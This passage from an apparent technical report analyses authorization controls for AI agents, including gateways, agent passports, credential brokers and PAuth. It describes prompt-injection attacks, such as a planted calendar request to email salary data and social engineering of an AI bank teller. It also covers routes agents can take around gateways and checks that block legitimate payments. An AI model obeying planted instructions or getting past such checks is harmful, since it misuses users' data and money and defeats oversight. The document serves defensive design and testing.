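The comparison works best if both sets of records share an identifier. In Kanno's test, the gateway gave each call a request identifier and a trace identifier. The permit office would need the payment system to store one of these with each refund. Otherwise, the office could match records by time and amount, but a $50 refund that bypassed the gateway might then match the decision for a different $50 refund made a minute earlier.

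The matching decision must be "allow", and the tool and amount must be the same in both records. Kanno's $2,000 refund matched a denial. A completed refund that matches a denial is strong evidence that the gateway was only logging. Two refunds that match the same decision also need an explanation, such as a tool that retried after a timeout and paid twice.

Missing records can produce false alarms. AWS generates decision records, but customers have to complete a one-time setup before they can view them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. By default, AWS includes only 1% of the recorded steps in its searchable trace summaries (AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* explains how to change this). If the office used those summaries, it would find decisions for roughly 100 of its 10,000 actions and might conclude that the agent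 had bypassed the gateway 9,900 times. The office needs the complete logs and can't use the overview charts on the gateway's dashboard instead, because AWS's *Gateway details* describes them as based on samples.

Even with complete records, the comparison misses several problems:

- It can't find actions in a system that the office forgot to include, or actions that a tool doesn't log. Many tools log changes but not every file that somebody reads.
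- It can't find a route that is open but that the agent hasn't used yet.
- It doesn't show whether the 9,940 decisions were right. A rule with a limit of $2,000 instead of $200 would still produce a perfect match.
- It finds a bypass only after the refund has gone out.

### A harmless refund that the service must refuse

The second check is to send a request that the rules forbid and confirm that it fails. The request must be harmless even if it succeeds, because the control may not work. For example, the permit office could pay itself a $201 fee with its own card, then request a refund of that payment using the agent's identity. If the limit doesn't work, the money goes back to the office.

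The tester should try this refund on every approved route to the payment system. These might include the refund tool, a second gateway that another team set up, and a nightly job that retries failed refunds. The tester should also try it from the code tool and by calling the refund function directly. Both attempts should fail, because those routes are supposed to be closed. AWS's tutorial tests its rule with refunds of $500 and $2,000, but sends both to the gateway. This tests the rule well but can't reveal whether another route exists.

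A refusal can be misleading, because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. The $201 refund would also fail if someone deleted the refund rule or misspelled the tool's name in the test. The recorded reason may not help. In Kanno's traces, the reason recorded for a denial was the absence of any "determining policies", which would fit all of these cases. The tester therefore needs a second request that must succeed, such as a $200 refund of another test payment. If the $200 refund succeeds and the $201 refund fails, the limit is in the right place and the gateway is enforcing it.

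The tester should send the actual tool call and not rely on the list of tools that the agent receives, because a tool missing from the list might still be callable. A model could get the tool's name from old code or documentation, and in Amazon Quick the chat agent kept answering after its menu had disappeared. AgentCore removes tools from the list if the rules would always deny them. AWS argues that a model can't call a tool it has no information about, and hiding tools probably does prevent many pointless attempts.

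This test covers only the routes and rules that the tester thought of. For example, a correct refusal of a $201 refund provides no evidence about the rule for sending email. The log comparison can find a route the tester missed, but only after the agent has used it. Neither check will find an unknown route that the agent hasn't used, so the restrictions on who can call the refund function and the payment system are still necessary.

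The permit office should repeat both checks whenever it changes a tool, a rule, a login setting or the gateway. Even gateway changes that seem unrelated to security are risky. Trend Micro notes that AWS's update command replaces the whole configuration, so an administrator who changes only the gateway's description and leaves out the policy engine might detach it. A tester can detect this within minutes using the must-refuse test, but should wait a few seconds after a rule change for it to take effect. The log comparison takes longer because the agent must first do some work under the new settings. The office should also run both checks on a schedule, in case AWS changes its software.

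## aiAuthZ and the Open Agent Passport: two designs for checking tool calls

AgentCore's gateway checks only the tool calls that reach it, so customers have to block other routes themselves. Two designs published in 2026 address this problem. aiAuthZ runs the check on a separate machine and offers three ways to block other routes. The Open Agent Passport puts the check inside the software that runs the agent and depends on that software to use it every time. Their designers have published tests of both, but mostly on calls that reached the check.

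### How aiAuthZ handles a request

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks who is making a request and whether that person is allowed to do what they ask. Most agents leave both checks to the language model. The aiAuthZ gateway runs them on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules or read the keys.

Suppose a clerk in the permit office asks the refund agent to refund a $150 fee:

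1. The clerk's software signs the message with the clerk's secret key. The signature covers the clerk's identity, the session, the content of the message, the time, and a random number that the software uses only once.
2. The gateway verifies the signature. It rejects messages from outside a five-minute window and any random number it has seen before, so an attacker who captures the message can't send it again.
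3. The gateway records the clerk as the session's active user and rejects messages from anybody else in that session.
4. The model proposes the refund. The program that hosts the agent sends the call to the gateway, along with the identifier of the clerk's latest verified message.
5. The gateway checks whether the clerk's role may use the refund tool, whether the details of the call are acceptable, and whether the call is within the rate limit. It denies any tool that the rules don't mention.
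6. The gateway records its decision and returns it to the host program.

The signature prevents text from giving anyone authority. If an email claims that the head of the office has approved a refund, the active user is still whoever signed the latest message. The signature doesn't help if an applicant hides an instruction in a document and the clerk asks the agent to read it. The agent is then acting under the clerk's own authority, and, as Kodathala acknowledges, only the rules about call details and rates restrict what happens next.

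Applicants who write to the agent directly also won't have signing keys. The office's web form would probably sign for all of them under one identity, so the gateway couldn't tell them apart. The office would also need to add its own $200 limit, because the built-in rules cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of written files, but not amounts of money.

Each entry in the audit record contains a digest (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry, so editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of digests. Somebody who controls the whole database could recompute every digest, so Kodathala recommends regularly storing the latest digest somewhere else. The gateway also holds a copy of every user's key and could in principle forge a clerk's signature. The record is therefore good evidence for the permit office but weaker for an outside investigator who doesn't trust the office.

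By default, the gateway only returns a decision and relies on the host program to obey it. With an optional setting, the gateway itself forwards allowed calls to the tool. The choice matters because Kodathala treats the host program as untrusted.

### Three ways to close the routes around the gateway

aiAuthZ governs only the tools routed through it. Kodathala tested it with two host programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on a similar check, lists other routes to close, including retries, alternative credentials, direct calls to a service, and background jobs. It warns against including uncovered routes in any claim about how much a check enforces.

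Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a conformance check, a small program that reads the configuration files of common host programs and reports a failure if the gateway appears alongside built-in tools that do the same job. The check takes little effort and catches a mistake that is easy to make. But its result is reliable only if the program can parse the configuration file, the running agent uses that file, and nobody changes it afterwards. Even then, the check only reports the route around the gateway, and somebody still has to close it.

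#### A network with one exit

The second remedy is to run the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files. A built-in web tool can still run, but its attempts to connect directly to the internet fail. Unlike the conformance check, this remedy doesn't require anyone to list the agent's tools, because the network blocks the connection whichever tool or script attempts it.

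The agent deployment guide from the AI company Anthropic describes two ways to build such a network. One is a container (an isolated environment for running software) with no network connection. It communicates through a local socket with an outside proxy, a server that forwards requests. The other is a private cloud network whose firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

Telling programs to use a proxy doesn't ensure that they do. Anthropic notes that some programs ignore the usual proxy settings and try to connect directly, which fails on a network with one exit but bypasses the proxy on an ordinary network.

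This remedy assumes that the proxy is strict. An agent can send data to any destination the proxy allows, and if the proxy relies on the destination name the program supplies, traffic can also reach other destinations. For example, if the permit office lets its code tool download software from a public site that also accepts uploads, the tool could send applicants' files there.

The network also has to be the agent's only way to cause an effect. The gate built in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the operating system to control network traffic, but its protection excludes shared files and communication between programs on the same machine. For instance, if a nightly job reads refund requests from a shared folder, an agent that can write to that folder can cause a refund without making a network connection.

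#### A credential broker

The third remedy, which Kodathala considers the strongest, is a credential broker. Only the gateway holds the payment system's key, and the agent's call contains a placeholder. After allowing the call, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the call to the payment system. A script that contacts the payment system directly has no key, so the payment system rejects its request. This works even if the network has an unnoticed hole.

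The broker works only if the payment system requires a key for every refund and the agent's machine has no other copy of that key. The second condition can easily fail. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports an audit that found keys scattered across startup scripts, workspace settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The fix was to run a proxy beside each agent and keep the keys in the proxy. An attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but can't read the keys, and the proxy limits the destinations, rate and size of requests.

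A broker must also send each key only to the right service. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own company's product with 16 checks from inside an agent's sandbox, all of which passed. A call to the code-hosting service GitHub succeeded with the broker's key, but the code in the sandbox couldn't find that key in its settings, the usual file locations or the request it had prepared. Three websites that return whatever they receive got no key. In one experiment, a call failed because the connection had been set up with the wrong kind of login, but the key stayed secret.

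This is a small test by the vendor, and it didn't cover redirects or an attacker who controls an approved destination. Still, it shows that the mechanism can work, and a customer could run similar checks on any broker.

The broker doesn't reduce a key's privileges. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk of an over-privileged key at 20 out of 25 without a broker and 15 with one. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent can misuse a key that it never sees. A broker that adds its key to any request would be another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

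Some brokers therefore restrict the action as well as the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) gives the agent a narrow permission that it can't pass on, which resembles the capabilities Hardy preferred. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP design, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and the credential holder carries out only the matching operation. The refund agent's broker could then use its key only to refund $150 on one particular payment.

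#### Why the permit office needs both

Kodathala's ranking makes sense for refunds, because the payment system rejects anyone without a key. But sending an applicant's file to an outside website may not need a key. The restricted network can prevent that, but the broker can't. The two remedies cover different actions, so the permit office should use both.

GitHub combines them in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on software projects. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in a container on a private network behind a firewall, and separate containers hold the keys for the model and the tools. Isolating the agent has a drawback, because coding agents need many programs and files to be useful. GitHub didn't want to duplicate all of them in the container, so it gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files and hides selected folders.

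GitHub also assumes that an agent without keys can still do harm, for example by flooding a project with pointless bug reports. The agent can therefore only propose changes while it runs. Once it finishes, other software filters the proposals by type, number and content. A permit office could hold refunds in the same way, although applicants would wait longer for their money.

### Tests of aiAuthZ

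Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and a single dangerous tool call counted as a failure. One model refused every attack. The others that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 75%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no dangerous call from any model got through.

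The last result is unsurprising because the rules denied the dangerous tools to the caller's role, so any working gateway would have blocked them. Kodathala concedes this but argues that the gateway is valuable because it produces the same outcome with every model. That consistency is an advantage for an organization that changes models often.

A comparison on nine cases from the same study is better evidence for the signed messages. The full design blocked the attack in all nine, while a version that checked only the details of the call blocked four. In the other five, an outsider posed as the owner and used a tool the owner legitimately needed, so telling them apart required a signature rather than rules about the tool. The simpler version imitated the Open Agent Passport's approach without using its software, so the comparison tests the approaches rather than the products.

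Kodathala also ran a live gateway, which blocked all four dangerous calls a model sent it. On a separate machine, the gateway refused a shell command from a user who wasn't the owner. The conformance check correctly passed a locked-down configuration and failed one that still had overlapping built-in tools. But the published experiments don't include an agent trying to escape the restricted network or act without the broker's keys. The evidence for the two stronger remedies is therefore mainly the reasoning behind them, plus tests of similar systems such as the one by Kenney and colleagues.

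### How the Open Agent Passport decides

The Open Agent Passport is a published specification with working software. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes how it intercepts tool calls with a hook, which is code that an agent framework (a software kit for building agents) runs before each call. The tool does not run until the hook receives a decision.

The decision point compares the call with the agent's passport, a signed file that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. An example passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The decision point denies the call if any of the following is true:

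- The passport is inactive, or doesn't list this kind of action.
- No set of rules exists for this kind of action.
- The agent's identity hasn't passed a strict enough verification.
- The call breaks one of the rules, for example by exceeding the payment limit.

Otherwise it allows the call, unless the passport requires a person's approval. Under the specification, such calls are escalated to a human, but the software available in March didn't implement this yet. The decision doesn't involve a language model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. If the decision service is unavailable, the hook denies the call, although an operator can change this setting.

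The system signs both the passport and the record of each decision with public-key signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the private key can create. An outside auditor can therefore check a decision record without being able to forge one, which isn't possible with aiAuthZ's shared keys. The signature proves what the service decided but doesn't show what the tool did afterwards. The passport identifies the agent, not the person instructing it, so it wouldn't distinguish the clerk from an outsider who gained access to the same agent.

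The design works only if the framework runs the hook every time and enforces its decision. Uchibeke lists this as an assumption and says the decision procedure alone can't prove it. Khan examined the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used frameworks. Five could pause an action for approval, but in all five a second action running in parallel could take effect during the pause. This happened 215 times in 1,200 runs with real models. Khan did not test the passport's hook, which should check the second action separately, but the finding is a good reason to test a framework's controls rather than rely on its documentation.

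The hook also doesn't run for network connections that a script opens itself, because they aren't tool calls. Zhou and Zhang point out that restricting the environment where tools run covers paths that checks in the framework may miss. Uchibeke likewise recommends combining the passport with a sandbox.

### The trial with a $5,000 prize

In March 2026, Uchibeke's company ran a public competition in which players chatted with an AI bank teller and tried to persuade it to transfer simulated money. Over 1,151 sessions, the decision point made 4,437 decisions and denied 2,419 calls. The competition had five levels with different policies. Uchibeke, in *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*, gives the success rate for each:

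| Level | What the policy allowed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 74.6% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 15.4% |
| 3 | One approved recipient, up to $500 | 18.0% |
| 4 | One approved recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 87.2% |
| 5 | No transfers | 0% |

The main result is that players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts at the first level, which had a permissive policy, and in none of 879 at Level 5, the last level, which had a restrictive one. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for completing Level 5.

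Uchibeke also reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision in a separate benchmark. This covers processing on the company's server but not the network trip to it. A version that runs on the customer's own machine took 174 milliseconds. Either delay is tolerable for a tool that takes a second or more.

#### How much zero in 879 can prove

Zero successes in 879 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt independently had a probability p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^879. The upper end of a 95% confidence bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

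(1 − p)^879 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/879 ≈ 0.34%

This shortcut, dividing three by the number of attempts, is called the rule of three. It assumes that the attempts are independent, but they weren't, because the same player often tried several times. Uchibeke's later dataset, which excludes empty and unusable messages, has 853 attempts at Level 5 from 210 sessions. Counting sessions instead of attempts gives 3/210, or about 1.4%.

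The policy weakens the result more than the sample size does. In *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, Uchibeke describes Level 5 as "unwinnable by design". The agent's passport had no permitted actions, no approved recipients and a limit of zero. The result therefore puts a bound on how often the software might have malfunctioned while denying everything. It provides very little evidence about a policy that has to allow some transfers and block others.

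The same software also ran at Level 1, where it allowed 581 of the 586 calls it received because the policy permitted them. The drop from 74.6% to zero therefore compares two policies, not results with and without the check. The permit office could get the same result by forbidding its agent to issue any refunds.

The players at the two levels were comparable but not the same, because they chose which levels to attempt. Level 5 attracted more persistent players, while Level 1 was a tutorial with no prize. This probably doesn't undermine the result, since the more determined attackers faced the stricter policy, but it's another reason not to attribute the gap between 74.6% and zero to one change.

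The Level 4 result is more useful for a deployer. The policy at that level looked strict, but 87.2% of attempts succeeded because players learned what it required and got the agent to submit transfers that met those requirements, which the decision point correctly allowed. In the permit office, an "approved" field that the model can fill in would have the same weakness.

Every result covers only intercepted calls. The agent had one tool for moving money, and the check ran before each call to it. The competition therefore provides no evidence about agents that also have a code tool or a second route to the payment system.

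### The same attacks with and without the check

A follow-up study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), made a much better comparison because it used the same policies, attacks and models in both conditions. It replayed 4,371 of the competition's attacks against 14 models. In one condition the bank carried out every transfer the model requested, and in the other the check examined each request first.

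At Levels 2 to 4, where the policies allowed only some recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check. With it, they did so in none of 69,297 runs, 25,370 of which still included a successful payment. The check refused 148 calls because of the recipient. This is good evidence that the check can enforce a list of recipients without stopping all payments.

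Without the check, the models failed in 0.18% of runs. These 140 failures came from 24 of 790 sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them. Attackers therefore beat at least one unprotected model in about 3% of sessions. With the check, they never succeeded, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.38% on the rate per session. That rate matters more to the permit office than the rate per run, because an applicant who finds a message that works can send it again.

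Most of the 140 failures involved text that falsely indicated the agent had already verified the recipient. This text worked on seven of the models when the attackers' earlier messages were included. It had no effect on the check, which compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, even without the check. The passport still seems worthwhile for an organization using one of them, though it would be reasonable to question the need. Uchibeke argues that a modest competition doesn't represent the worst that attackers can do, and that success against one model rarely predicted success against another. Both points seem right, and the check adds little overhead.

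The study covers payments through one tool in a simulated bank. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the check, discloses the conflict of interest. The company has released the data and the analysis script, so readers can recompute the headline figures.

### Legitimate work that the checks blocked

Neither the competition nor the replay shows how often the Open Agent Passport blocks legitimate work, because every request came from an attacker. The check allowed 99.27% of the transfer calls it examined at Levels 2 to 4, but Uchibeke warns against treating this as a measure of accuracy or usefulness. In the live competition, 173 denials were for malformed calls, such as ones with a missing field. A legitimate agent that made a malformed call would also be denied.

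Kodathala measured the gateway's effect on legitimate tasks, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. Across two models, it blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. But without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

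The 80% figure is very rough. If one blocked payment lowered it by 20 percentage points, the test probably had only about five ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded against either model without the gateway, so in this test the gateway blocked some useful work and prevented no successful attacks. Kodathala acknowledges a net loss here.

A list of known payees would work badly for the permit office because many applicants are asking for their first refund. The office's rule of refunding only the original card avoids this problem.

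The office can estimate its rate of wrongful refusals by submitting refunds that staff approved last year to the decision point, without paying them out. If it tries 300 representative refunds and the check refuses none, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. It should test unusual cases separately, such as partial refunds and replaced cards, because a random sample may contain few of them. When the check refuses a legitimate refund, sending that case to a clerk is safer than immediately loosening the rule for everyone.

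An outage of the passport's decision service can also stop legitimate work, because the default setting then blocks every refund. The office therefore needs clerks who can issue urgent refunds by hand.

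## One request checked at the agent, at a gateway and at the tool

aiAuthZ and the Open Agent Passport both check a call before it reaches the tool. A company can also put the check in the tool itself. The location matters because most of the information needed to judge a request is on the agent's side, but only the tool's side can stop a request that arrives by an unexpected route. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this by following one request from start to finish. It is a worked example on paper, so it explains what each check could do, not how often real systems get it right.

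### A salary request hidden in an invitation

A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. An outsider has planted a sentence in one of the invitations, asking the assistant to send the user's salary information to an address outside the company.

In the complete design, the system first records what the task permits, which is reading this week's calendar. The check allows the assistant to list the meetings. When the invitations come back, the system labels their text as untrusted. The model then proposes looking up the salary in the human resources (HR) system. The check refuses because the task doesn't cover that system and the proposal came from untrusted text. The model also proposes an email to the outside address, and the check refuses that too. The system logs the decision and shows it to the user, who can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or set a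 narrower permission.

Neither refusal depends on recognizing the planted sentence as an attack, which is a big advantage because attackers can always rephrase. But the example is easy because the task involves no email. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to everyone attending, the task would permit some email, perhaps to outside addresses, and the check would depend much more on the label.

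### What each check knows and what it can stop

Surapani and colleagues distinguish a check beside the model from one in the orchestrator, the program that runs the whole task. A check beside the model receives the name of the email tool and the recipient's address. It can block the email, but it can't determine that the address came from an invitation unless another component supplies that fact. A check in the orchestrator has access to the task's history, so it can refuse the email because of where the address came from. Both checks fail if the assistant hands some of the work to a second agent with its own connection to the email tool, because neither receives that agent's calls.

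*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes software that narrows this gap by attaching checks to four agent frameworks and two common Python libraries for making web requests. A script that contacts the mail provider through one of those libraries triggers a check, but a script that uses a different library doesn't until somebody adds support for it. A separate policy engine verifies the caller's identity, so the agent's software can't make one up, but the engine can only block requests that reach it.

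A gateway in front of the mail service receives a request with a valid token and an external recipient. Without information about the task, it has to either refuse all external email or let this one through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes sending the gateway more information, including who delegated the task and whether the instruction came from the user or from content the agent retrieved. The gateway could then refuse the salary email but still allow one the user had asked for. It could also send a permitted but consequential action to a person for review. However, the agent's side has to report where the instruction came from, so a faulty or compromised orchestrator could mislabel the planted sentence as the user's own words.

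The gateway can check only the calls that reach it. In *Mandato* (2026), tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's identity, so agents cannot bypass it by calling the servers directly. The paper says agents and servers need no modification, but someone still has to configure every server to reject other callers.

A gateway may not apply its rules to every call it receives. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a gateway that treats calls to tools missing from its catalogue as outside its policy. aiAuthZ denies such calls, which is safer when teams add tools often.

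A check in the mail service can refuse an email that bypassed both the orchestrator and the gateway. For this reason, the gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds to the tool's own authorization instead of replacing it. But the mail service usually receives only a credential and a message, so it can't distinguish the planted request from a genuine one.

The table combines the locations in Surapani and colleagues' review with the enforcement methods that Zhou and Zhang survey.

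| Where the check runs | What it normally knows | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that this model proposes | Where the text came from; other agents' calls |
| In the orchestrator | The steps so far and the source of each text | Calls that pass through this program | Calls from other programs |
| In code wrapped around a tool | Arguments | Calls that use the wrapper | Hidden side effects; the task |
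| At a gateway | Token, tool and arguments | Calls routed through it | Where the text came from; direct connections |
| In a sandbox or the operating system | Files, processes and network addresses | Access by any script inside it | Whether a permitted connection serves the task |
| In the service that acts | Credential and final operation | Any call to that service | The task's history; actions in other services |

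Checks closer to an action's final effect cover more of the routes to it, but they often need more translation between what they observe and the action a rule describes. Zhou and Zhang cite ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser agent's web requests. It can catch requests that a check in the agent framework would miss, but somebody has to work out which web requests amount to "making a purchase". If that mapping is wrong, the system will apply the rule to the wrong requests, even if its enforcement works as designed.

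An early check can also go out of date. Suppose the orchestrator approves an email with the attachment "summary.pdf", and another program replaces the file before the email goes out. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, ZTAC, that identifies the actual object before the decision and checks again at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object. Revoking the assistant's credential can also come too late, because it doesn't cancel an email that the mail service has already accepted. Only the mail service might still be able to stop that email, and nobody can recall the information after delivery.

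### Seven requirements and three configurations

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from their review and apply them to three configurations. The first is a single organization's MCP servers, which use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account at another service. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform. In the third, an agent in one organization delegates work to an agent in another.

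| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a person, through every agent in between | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State which operations, resources, recipients and period the task permits | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Never pass on more authority than the agent received | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted sources | None | None | None |
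| End the authority when the task ends or the user withdraws it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Have an independent component check each call before it takes effect | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep tamper-resistant records that identify who was responsible | Partial | Substantial | None |

The researchers judged the three configurations from documents and did not test them with attacks. Their review draws on 89 sources chosen from about 180. Two researchers separately rated how well ten types of mechanism meet each requirement. They initially disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings and settled those by discussion. They then scored the configurations on the same scale, using published specifications and official platform documentation for the first two. The two-organization configuration is an illustration, because the researchers found no documented implementation. Its column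 of "none" therefore reflects missing standards more than any real system.

A configuration can also score "substantial" for checking calls and still let the salary email through. On Bedrock Agents, AWS's access controls check every call, but they apply to actions and resources. If the calendar assistant's role has permission to use the email function, they allow the call whoever the recipient is. AgentCore, a different product, has a policy engine that can apply rules to a call's arguments.

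Surapani and colleagues consider tracing and call checks essential for a simple deployment with one organization, one agent and a fixed set of tools, but they treat a precise statement of the task's permissions as less urgent there. This is hard to reconcile with their own example. The calendar assistant could be such a deployment, and the system refuses the email partly because the task's written permissions don't include sending email.

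Their explanation for the low scores is more convincing. The components pass one another a credential, but not the task that justified it. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions, which nobody has narrowed for the current task.

### PAuth sends the task to the server

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which addresses this problem by sending the user's task to the servers that own the tools. Each server works out which calls the task implies. Ordinary OAuth permissions are much broader. A bank can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but the resulting permission typically doesn't specify an amount or a recipient.

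Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it, and both banks' servers receive it.
2. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model only translates and has no access to web pages or emails, where an attacker could plant instructions.
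3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines Chase's transfer. The researchers call this part a slice.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and how Citi produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature and compares the request with the slice.

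If B is the balance in the envelope, Chase's rule is:

recipient = Citi, amount = B/4, provided that B > 1,000

With B = 1,200, the condition holds and the amount has to be $300. If a planted instruction causes the agent to request $301, or to send the money to someone else, Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The agent can't invent a larger balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

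The program in step 2 is only the source of the rules and never runs. Software checks that it stays within the restricted language. If the model fails this check three times, the server authorizes no calls for the task and asks the user about each one. Most translation errors should therefore cause unnecessary questions rather than unauthorized payments.

PAuth would handle the calendar example without labelling the invitation. The mail server would receive the task "summarize this week's meetings", determine that it doesn't involve sending email, and ask the user before sending any. The HR server would do the same with the salary request. This gives the servers some of the context that a check at the tool usually lacks, but it reduces the user's privacy because the servers see the text of the task. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable if the servers are to check an untrusted agent.

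A fixed limit is still needed alongside a task-derived rule. If a clerk in the permit office asks for a $150 refund, the office's $200 limit would let the agent refund $199, but PAuth would flag the mismatch. If the clerk mistakenly asks for $5,000, PAuth would treat that as the authorized amount, and only the fixed limit would stop the refund.

### What the PAuth tests measured

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping, most of them adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls and let all 100 tasks run without further approval when the instructions were complete. The results were the same in AgentDojo, where everything runs in one program, and with separate servers exchanging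 envelopes over a network.

"Blocked" here means that the server prompted the user for permission. The tests therefore show that PAuth detected all 634 departures, but not that a user would have refused them. The researchers argue that people who must confirm every call end up approving automatically. PAuth should prompt users much less often, which may keep them attentive, but the study had no human participants.

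The wording of the tasks also affected the results. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question. The other 29 left out details or referred to information elsewhere. For example, one task was to update next month's rent payment, but it didn't give the amount. The revised version specified $1,200. Real users probably write more like the original. An agent can fill in the details and ask the user to approve the revised task, but the user then has to read it carefully.

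Text written by a model is harder to check because a server can't predict its exact wording, so PAuth represents it with a placeholder that matches nothing. If the user asked the calendar assistant to email a summary to a colleague, the mail server would probably ask for approval every time, unless the assistant wrote the summary first and included it in the task.

None of the 634 calls was missed, which is a good result, but the calls were not independent because calls for the same task tested the same set of rules. Applied to the 100 tasks instead, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of similar tasks with a missed call. The researchers also inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but they expect more errors on complex tasks.

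The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each server, depending on the model. A company running 1,000 tasks a month across five servers would pay at most about $190 a month. Without PAuth, confirming every call would take users far more time, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

### Servers that don't take part

PAuth works only on servers whose operators choose to install it, so its perfect test results don't apply to other servers. If the HR system had PAuth and the mail service didn't, PAuth would catch the salary lookup, but the assistant could still email the week's meetings to an outsider. Reading the calendar is part of the task, and nothing would check the email against the task.

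PAuth is fairly easy to install on an MCP server because it wraps the existing tools, and neither the tools nor the agent needs changes. However, many MCP servers only pass requests to another service, and a script with a valid password may be able to contact that service directly. A company therefore has to find out whether the check is in the service that sends the email or only in the MCP server in front of it.

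For services that won't install PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a company run a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and checks requests against PAuth's rules. This credential broker makes adoption easier, but the protection then depends on the broker being secure.

### The case for one central service

*Zanzibar*, by Pang, Caceres and colleagues, describes a central authorization service at Google. Hundreds of Google's services, including Calendar, Drive and YouTube, express their access rules in one common language. The paper lists consistent behavior across applications as one advantage over separate systems. In a company with agents, a central service could likewise ensure that "external recipient" means the same thing for email, shared files and calendar invitations.

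Making decisions centrally also preserves the cost savings of a common control. If each tool makes its own decisions, somebody has to assess every tool's rules and the software that evaluates them.

Some limits also require shared records. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the main agent delegates this to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two. A central service can prevent this by reserving the item for one agent before it buys. The service has to check and reserve in a single step, or both agents could find the item available at the same moment.

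The usual objection to a shared gateway is that it creates a single point of failure. Security Boulevard (2025), summarizing NIST's guidelines for protecting APIs, notes that a shared gateway is often easier to set up but can create scaling and reliability problems. Google kept Zanzibar, its shared authorization service, available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, but used more than 10,000 servers to do so. A smaller company has less traffic but is unlikely to match that reliability.

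A company can centralize decisions without sending every call through one gateway. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a design for engineering software that keeps policies in a central service and intercepts calls at gateways and beside individual tools. The prototype covers only part of the design and doesn't yet connect to a company's identity system. Still, separating decisions from enforcement makes sense for inheritance, because a company can reuse the assessment of the central service and test each enforcement point separately.

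Those tests are necessary because code beside a tool can also be wrong. In the same study, a piece of connecting software reported that an engineering result met its requirements, although the recorded facts showed that it did not.

### What combining the checks costs

Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places because no single location has both the task's history and control of every route. The simplest drawback is delay. They estimate that a full policy check could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and some tasks involve hundreds of calls. Two checks of 100 milliseconds each would add 20 seconds to a task with 100 calls. They suggest a quick check for low-risk calls and a full check for the rest, but an attacker might then try to make a dangerous call look low-risk.

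Keeping the rules consistent is a more serious problem. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three teams that maintain rules for a gateway, an agent framework and the software around the tools. Somebody changes a rule in two of these places and forgets the third. In the calendar example, the gateway might treat a former contractor's domain as external while the mail tool still treats it as internal. Both checks would appear to work, but an email to that domain would be sent if it bypassed the gateway.

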